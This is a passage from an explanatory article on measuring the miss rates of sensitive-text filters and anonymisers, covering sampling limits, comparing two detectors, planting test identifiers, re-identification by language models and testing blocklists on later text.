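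The rule puts an upper limit on a filter's miss rate only if all n cases are sensitive documents. An operator who reads 300 passed documents and finds nothing sensitive knows only that at most about 1% of the passed documents are misses. If the filter passed 100,000 documents and caught 1,000 sensitive ones, it could have missed up to 1,000 more, so its recall could be as low as 50%. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 of the documents that passed the biology filter are sensitive, someone would have to read about 30,000 of them and find none that are sensitive.

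The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, but twenty copies of a press release add little more information than one. *CyberCane* (Hakim, Afzal and colleagues, 2026) tested software for detecting phishing emails on a collection with four versions of every email. Allowing for the similarity between versions roughly doubled the margins of error for false alarms. Because margins shrink with the square root of the sample size, doubling them is equivalent to losing three-quarters of the sample.

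The reader also has to recognise a miss. A colleague who has never heard of Fable will overlook "Fable finished the migration overnight" just as the filter did. If readers recognise 80% of the misses, the limit rises from 3/n to 3.75/n. They may recognise a far smaller share when the names are only a week old. Like the Good–Turing estimate, the result holds only for text similar to the sample.

### Comparing two detectors

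Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and counting how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. The same calculation works for two detectors that read the same documents:

total ≈ n1 · n2 / m

Here n1 and n2 are the numbers of sensitive documents that the first and second detectors catch, and m is the number that both catch. All three are counted after someone has removed the false alarms.

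Suppose a keyword list catches 60 sensitive documents, a classifier catches 50, and 30 documents are caught by both. The classifier caught half of the list's 60. If it also caught half of the documents that the list missed, its 50 are half of the total, so there are about 100 sensitive documents (60 × 50 / 30). Together the two detectors found 80, which leaves about 20 that both missed. The operator can make this estimate without reading any of the text that both detectors let through.

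The estimate depends heavily on the overlap, as the table shows for the same 60 and 50 catches.

| Caught by both | Caught by at least one | Estimated total | Estimated misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 40 | 70 | 75 | 5 |
| 10 | 100 | 300 | 200 |

If the same documents are easy for both detectors to catch, the overlap grows and the estimate of misses is too low. With 40 documents in common, the formula gives five misses, although the real number could be 30. The estimate is far too high if the detectors specialise in different things. For example, if the list catches names and the classifier catches descriptions, they may have only ten documents in common. Small counts also make the result unstable. If the detectors catch 12 and 8 documents, an overlap of three gives an estimated total of 32, and an overlap of two gives 48.

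This method works worst on new names. If another 50 documents mention only a product that neither detector recognises, all three counts stay the same, and the estimate remains 100 when the true total is 150. Pairing a list with a classifier of the same age therefore makes the filter seem to miss less than it does. A better second detector is a person who follows the news and reads a random sample of all the text, both caught and passed. Because the sample is random, the share of the person's finds that the list also caught is a fair estimate of the list's recall.

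### Planting names and counting the survivors

An operator who puts the names into the text knows how many there are without having to estimate. Hakim and colleagues tested the redactor in their phishing detector this way. The redactor removes personal details before the software sends any of an email's text to an outside service. It uses patterns to find things like phone numbers, and a small language model to find the names of people and places.

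They first searched 26,075 redacted emails for anything that still looked like an identifier. They found IP addresses, which identify devices on a network, in 690 emails, because the redactor had no rule for them. But a search like this finds only the kinds of identifier someone has written a pattern for, so it can't measure recall. The researchers therefore planted ten kinds of invented identifier in each of 200 emails, once after a cue such as "My SSN is" and once without one. They excluded 63 of the 4,000 plantings because markers around the planted text had interfered with the language model.

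| Planted identifier | Removed, with a cue | Removed, without a cue |
|---|---|---|
| Six kinds with a regular format, such as phone and card numbers | 100% | 100% |
| Person's name | 94.4% | 79.8% |
| Street address | 77.2% | 83.0% |
| Date of birth | 73.8% | 77.3% |
| IP address | 0% | 0% |

Each figure comes from about 195 plantings, so even the perfect scores have a margin of error. Hakim and colleagues give a lower limit of 98% for a perfect score, close to the 98.5% implied by the rule of three.

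The failures on dates, addresses and IP addresses came from gaps in the rules. The redactor removed dates in three formats every time and missed every date that began with the day. It also left house numbers in place when the street name ended in one of two words missing from its list. With new rules for all three kinds, it scored 100% on the same test. Hakim and colleagues point out that this score isn't independent evidence, since they wrote the new rules after seeing the failures.

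The new rules did not help with people's names. Without a cue, the redactor removed 57% of the African first names and 96% of the Arabic ones. The researchers attribute this gap to the language model. Each group had only 20 to 45 names, so the figures are rough, but the average of 79.8% hides the difference. A filter for product names could be just as uneven, with high recall for names like GPT-6 and low recall for names like Fable.

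An operator can check what a filter misses by planting invented product names. "The AI model Norvane 2" contains a much stronger cue than "Norvane was slow today", so a test that uses only sentences like the first will overstate recall. Hakim and colleagues think their own rates are probably optimistic because identifiers are easier to find in template sentences than in natural ones. Planting also can't show whether the filter misses kinds of identifiers that nobody thought to plant.

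Using real identifiers avoids the template problem, but a person then has to decide which ones are personal. In a separate check of 28 emails, an annotator marked 25 identifiers as personal, and eight of them appeared to leak. Seven of those eight turned out to be mailing-list names or ordinary words such as "details".

### Asking a model to name the company

A filter can remove every planted name and still leave enough for a reader to work out who the text is about. A re-identification test checks for this by asking a person or a model to name the subject of a sanitised text. Finance researchers have used the test on a large scale. They want to know whether a language model could have predicted share prices from old news, so they have to hide which company the news is about. If the model can identify the company, its answer may come from training data about what happened next.

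Glasserman and Lin (2023), in *Assessing Look-Ahead Bias in Stock Return Predictions Generated By GPT Sentiment Analysis*, used string replacement to hide company names in headlines. Their program took a company's official name, dropped endings such as "Inc", and replaced any sufficiently similar text in a headline with "Blahblahblah". It also searched for abbreviations and for up to 20 of the company's products and services, which it got from Google's Knowledge Graph, a public database of facts.

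The program changed 180,237 of 181,908 headlines from Thomson Reuters, but only 100,401 of 129,431 headlines collected from the web. Glasserman and Lin left the other headlines unchanged, reasoning that these didn't directly mention the company. Many probably didn't, but a headline also comes out unchanged when the program misses a name.

In one of their own examples, a headline about Microsoft, the program replaced "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but missed "Halo Infinite", a Microsoft game that wasn't among the products it searched for. Another headline reports merger talks between two chip makers, AMD and Xilinx. The program hid only one company at a time, so anyone who remembers the deal can work out the hidden name from the visible one.

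A text can be easy to identify even without any of the obvious names. In *Named Entity Swapping for Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus*, Greve and Sablica (2025) removed company names, executives' names and web addresses from 35 companies' earnings calls, in which managers present quarterly results. They then gave short passages to two models. Gemini 2.5 Flash identified the right company for 93% of the passages and GPT-4o for 89%.

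In an AMD call from January 2015, for example, many models can identify the company from the words "Financial Analyst Day", a date in May and New York. Greve and Sablica then swapped the names of other organisations and products between similar passages from different companies, which reduced the two models' accuracy to 60% and 56%. They tested only passages that their method had selected for a swap, about 4% of the total in each run. The models would probably do worse on a typical passage, because the selected passages contain organisation or product names that can serve as clues.

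The test becomes a repair tool if someone acts on its results. Engelberg and colleagues (2025) call their version entity neutering. William Mullins of the University of California, San Diego, describes the procedure in the abstract of a talk:

1. A language model masks terms connected with the company.
2. It paraphrases the text.
3. An independent model tries to name the company.
4. If that model succeeds, the process starts again. If it fails, the text is finished.

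The researchers applied this procedure to more than 500,000 financial news articles. Afterwards, ChatGPT and other models identified the companies no more often than by guessing. This result is much stronger than the one from swapping names, partly because the procedure keeps revising a text until the test model fails to identify the company.

But a model can fail by chance. If it would name the company in 30% of attempts, a single attempt has a 70% chance of wrongly counting the text as clean. The chance that ten attempts all fail is about 3%, so asking several times makes the test much stricter.

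The wording of the question also affects the answer. Bissias, Bagdasarian and Levine (2026), in *Contrastive Privacy*, gave Gemini 3 Pro a photograph of Leonardo DiCaprio and John Kerry with their faces hidden. When they asked whether anything in the picture could identify DiCaprio, the model identified him as the person on the right. Its answer was no when they asked whether it could identify him conclusively. When they asked who the two people were without suggesting a name, it named Nigel Farage and Tucker Carlson.

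A model can answer wrongly even when the information is still in the text. After one exchange of names, both of Greve and Sablica's models confused Cadence with its rival Synopsys, because each passage now contained clues to the other company. A reader who knew about the exchange might be able to reverse it. Paudel, Mandal and colleagues (2026) also distinguish sanitisation that really hides a private detail from sanitisation that leads a model to a confident wrong answer.

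The test also needs a model with up-to-date information. A model whose training ended in August 2026 can't identify "the model OpenAI shelved in September" unless it has a search tool or is given recent articles.

Someone who has the original documents can search them for a distinctive phrase from the sanitised text instead of guessing. Lison and Anderson (2025) use a similar search to counter this. Their program finds phrases that occur, alone or in combination, in fewer than a chosen number of documents, and a language model rewrites the text until a search no longer leads back to the source.

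### What repeated masking costs

A loop that keeps masking until nobody can identify the company may also remove what makes the text useful. According to Mullins, this loss is small. When the test model could no longer identify the company, a model that judged whether the news was good or bad gave the same answer for the original and masked texts more than 90% of the time. Its answers predicted share returns about equally well for both versions.

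In *Anonymization and Information Loss*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) found a larger loss. They had GPT-4o-mini read earnings calls and estimate the chance that S&P would downgrade the company's credit rating within a year. The calls took place after the model's training cutoff, so it couldn't have remembered the outcomes. It read the original of each call, a version masked by named-entity recognition, and a version produced by the procedure of Engelberg and colleagues.

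Estimates from both masked versions predicted downgrades, but less well than estimates from the original. The masked estimates added nothing statistically significant to the original one. The researchers found similar losses with other models and tasks, including short news headlines.

An announcement of 10,000 layoffs is probably bad news about a failing retailer, but it may be a sign of good cost control at a profitable technology company. The two announcements read the same when the name and the number are masked. Wu and colleagues attribute about 41% of the loss to missing evidence or to the model choosing a different passage as evidence, and the other 59% to the model citing the same passage but judging it differently.

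Engelberg and colleagues treat the difference between original and neutered text as an upper limit on how much the model benefits from having later events in its training data. Wu and colleagues object that the difference persists when the training data includes no later events, so part of it must come from information lost in neutering. Glasserman and Lin found that masking sometimes helps, since masked headlines produced higher trading returns than the originals for the years covered by the model's training. They think the model's general knowledge of a company had interfered with its assessment of the headline. For headlines from after that period, the advantage was no longer statistically significant overall, so it is weak evidence that masking improves a text.

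Wu and colleagues also cite work showing that models can often reconstruct names and dates from masked text. A sanitiser can therefore remove useful information and still fail to hide the company, which is a good reason to measure both how much useful information it removes and how well it hides the company.

### Testing for associations without listing them

The re-identification test gives a yes-or-no result, and it works only if the tester knows the right answer. Bissias and colleagues propose a test that measures how strongly a sanitised text is still associated with the hidden subject. It requires reference texts known to be about the subject, but nobody has to list the details that might reveal the subject.

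Let x be the text under test, y a reference text, and S(x) and S(y) their sanitised versions. D is a distance in meaning, which is small for similar texts. The sanitised text passes if, for every reference text:

D(S(x), y) + δ > D(S(x), S(y))

The sanitised text S(x) must not be closer to the original reference text y than to the sanitised version of y by more than a tolerance δ. The two versions of y differ only in what the sanitiser changed, so if S(x) is closer to the original, it probably still contains something related to what the sanitiser removed from y.

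If S(x) is at a distance of 0.50 from the original reference text and 0.42 from the sanitised one, it passes even with δ at zero, because it is closer to the sanitised text. If the distances are 0.40 and 0.55, it is closer to the original by 0.15, and the researchers call this difference a violation. They call the score for a collection its resolution. It is the largest violation among all pairs of texts, and the best possible score is zero.

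To measure the distance between two texts, a similarity model converts each text into a list of numbers (an embedding) that represents its meaning. The distance D is one minus the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings.

Bissias and colleagues asked 15 language models to hide which film series 49 Reddit comments were about, in this case *The Avengers*. None reached a score of zero. One model removed "Iron Man" and "Avengers" from a comment but left "superhero movie", which linked the comment to another that listed *Avengers* among other superhero films. The same pair of comments produced the worst violation for three other models.

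An entity-recognition program with a hand-picked set of things to remove scored a perfect zero on nine of the comments but 0.18 on all 49. Adding documents can't improve the score, because it adds pairs to compare. A perfect score on a few documents is therefore weak evidence, just as it is under the rule of three.

Whether "superhero movie" counts as a miss depends on what the filter is for. The phrase narrows down the subject but fits hundreds of films, so a reader might never guess the right series. The test finds associations, but a person has to judge whether they matter.

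The leaks were more obvious when the researchers ran four off-the-shelf tools, with the most inclusive standard settings, on 1,841 emails that mention Ken Lay, the former head of Enron.

| Tool | Worst violation | Emails still containing "Ken Lay" |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy Filter | 0.30 | 225 (12.2%) |
| Amazon Comprehend | 0.20 | 9 (0.5%) |
| Microsoft Presidio | 0.19 | 17 (0.9%) |
| Google Cloud DLP | 0.14 | 0 |

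For comparison with these scores, Bissias and colleagues measured the association between short descriptions of oranges and of lemons in a similar way. It was 0.085 or less in 99% of pairs, and the worst leak from each tool was above that level.

For the first three tools, a pair with the worst violation included an email that still contained Lay's full name, which an ordinary search would also have found. Google's tool removed the name everywhere but left a sentence saying that the recipient had sold "$101 million worth of Enron stock" while urging employees to buy. A search for the name would not find that sentence. But the score depends only on the worst pair, so it doesn't show how often a tool fails. For example, Comprehend left the name in about half as many emails as Presidio but scored slightly worse.

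The result also depends on the similarity model. Bissias and colleagues scored 94 sanitised versions of a set of DiCaprio photographs with three image-similarity models. The models gave perfect scores to 4, 11 and 2 versions, and no version got a perfect score from all three. In one version that got a perfect score from one model, the actor's name was still legible on a wall behind him. One of the researchers had adjusted the sanitisation until that model gave a good score, which is the same problem as testing a filter on the material used to build it.

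The similarity model must have been trained on the subject, so the test is weakest for new names. The researchers showed this with 100 generated pictures of a child who doesn't exist. After a program had hidden the child's head and skin, a standard similarity model gave the pictures a score of zero. When the researchers trained the model further on pictures of the child, the same edited pictures scored 0.148. The score returned to zero only when they hid the clothes too.

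For the Reddit test, Bissias and colleagues chose comments from 2019 so that the similarity model's training data would probably cover the films. If a model's training data doesn't mention GPT-6 Astra, the model may not link that name to a description of the product, and the description would pass the filter. The researchers suggest using several similarity models and training them on material about the subject, but there may not be much material yet about a product announced yesterday.

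### Text from after the list was made

The most direct way to test whether a filter misses new names is to build it from text up to a certain date and measure its recall on later text. An operator can do this without waiting for new documents by testing an archived blocklist from 2024 on documents from 2025. Writing an "old" list from memory is less reliable, because the author already knows the later names. If the filter includes a language model, the test documents also have to be newer than that model's training cutoff.

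A reviewer then labels a random sample of the later documents without seeing the filter's decisions, and notes whether each sensitive document contains a name already in use on the cutoff date. The table shows invented results for a list completed at the end of 2024, with 200 sensitive documents from each month.

| Month of the text | Older names: caught / total | Only newer names: caught / total | Overall recall |
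|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | 180 / 200 | 0 / 0 | 90% |
| June 2025 | 126 / 140 | 12 / 60 | 69% |
| December 2025 | 72 / 80 | 24 / 120 | 48% |

Throughout the year, the list catches 90% of the documents with older names and 20% of those with only newer ones. Its overall recall still falls by almost half, because a growing share of the documents mention only newer products. Measuring recall separately for the two groups also helps the maintainer decide what to do, because more frequent updates would help here but not if recall were falling for older names too.

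As with trained classifiers, a random split of the documents would hide the decline. Hakim and colleagues found a similar problem in an earlier version of their phishing study. It had divided the emails at random, so 96% of the test emails had another version of the same message in the training data. The detector caught 99.7% of the phishing emails that had another version there and 82.1% of those that didn't. Later text can also contain reprints and forwarded messages, so whoever prepares the test should remove near-duplicates of older documents.

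Their main experiment shows how badly a detector's setting can carry over to different text. They set several trained detectors to flag 1% of the legitimate emails in older public collections. When the older legitimate mail dated from 2002, the detectors flagged between 20% and 23% of the legitimate emails in a collection from 2025. These are false alarms, not misses, and the collections differed in more than age. Detectors set on mail from a single academic mailing list did far worse than those set on a broad collection from 2008. This is a reason for operators to test on later text from their organisation's own files, not just on any recent collection.

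In the same study, adding up to 50 recent phishing emails to the detector's comparison examples raised its recall by less than one percentage point, probably because the emails it had missed didn't resemble the new examples. Similarly, if a maintainer adds the names that a test on later text revealed, the filter will catch them, but its recall for next year's names may hardly change.

Filters that use context may stay accurate longer than keyword lists. The GDELT Project, which monitors news around the world, argues that the grammatical cues around people's names change slowly, so a model trained in 2021 can still recognise most names of people in text from 2023. A database that connects the different forms of a name needs constant updating. GDELT offers this as a general observation without measurements, and people's names are easier to recognise than product names because words like "announced"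 or "Mr" often appear next to them. Running an old list and an old context-based classifier on the same later documents would show how much of the classifier's advantage remains for a name like Fable.
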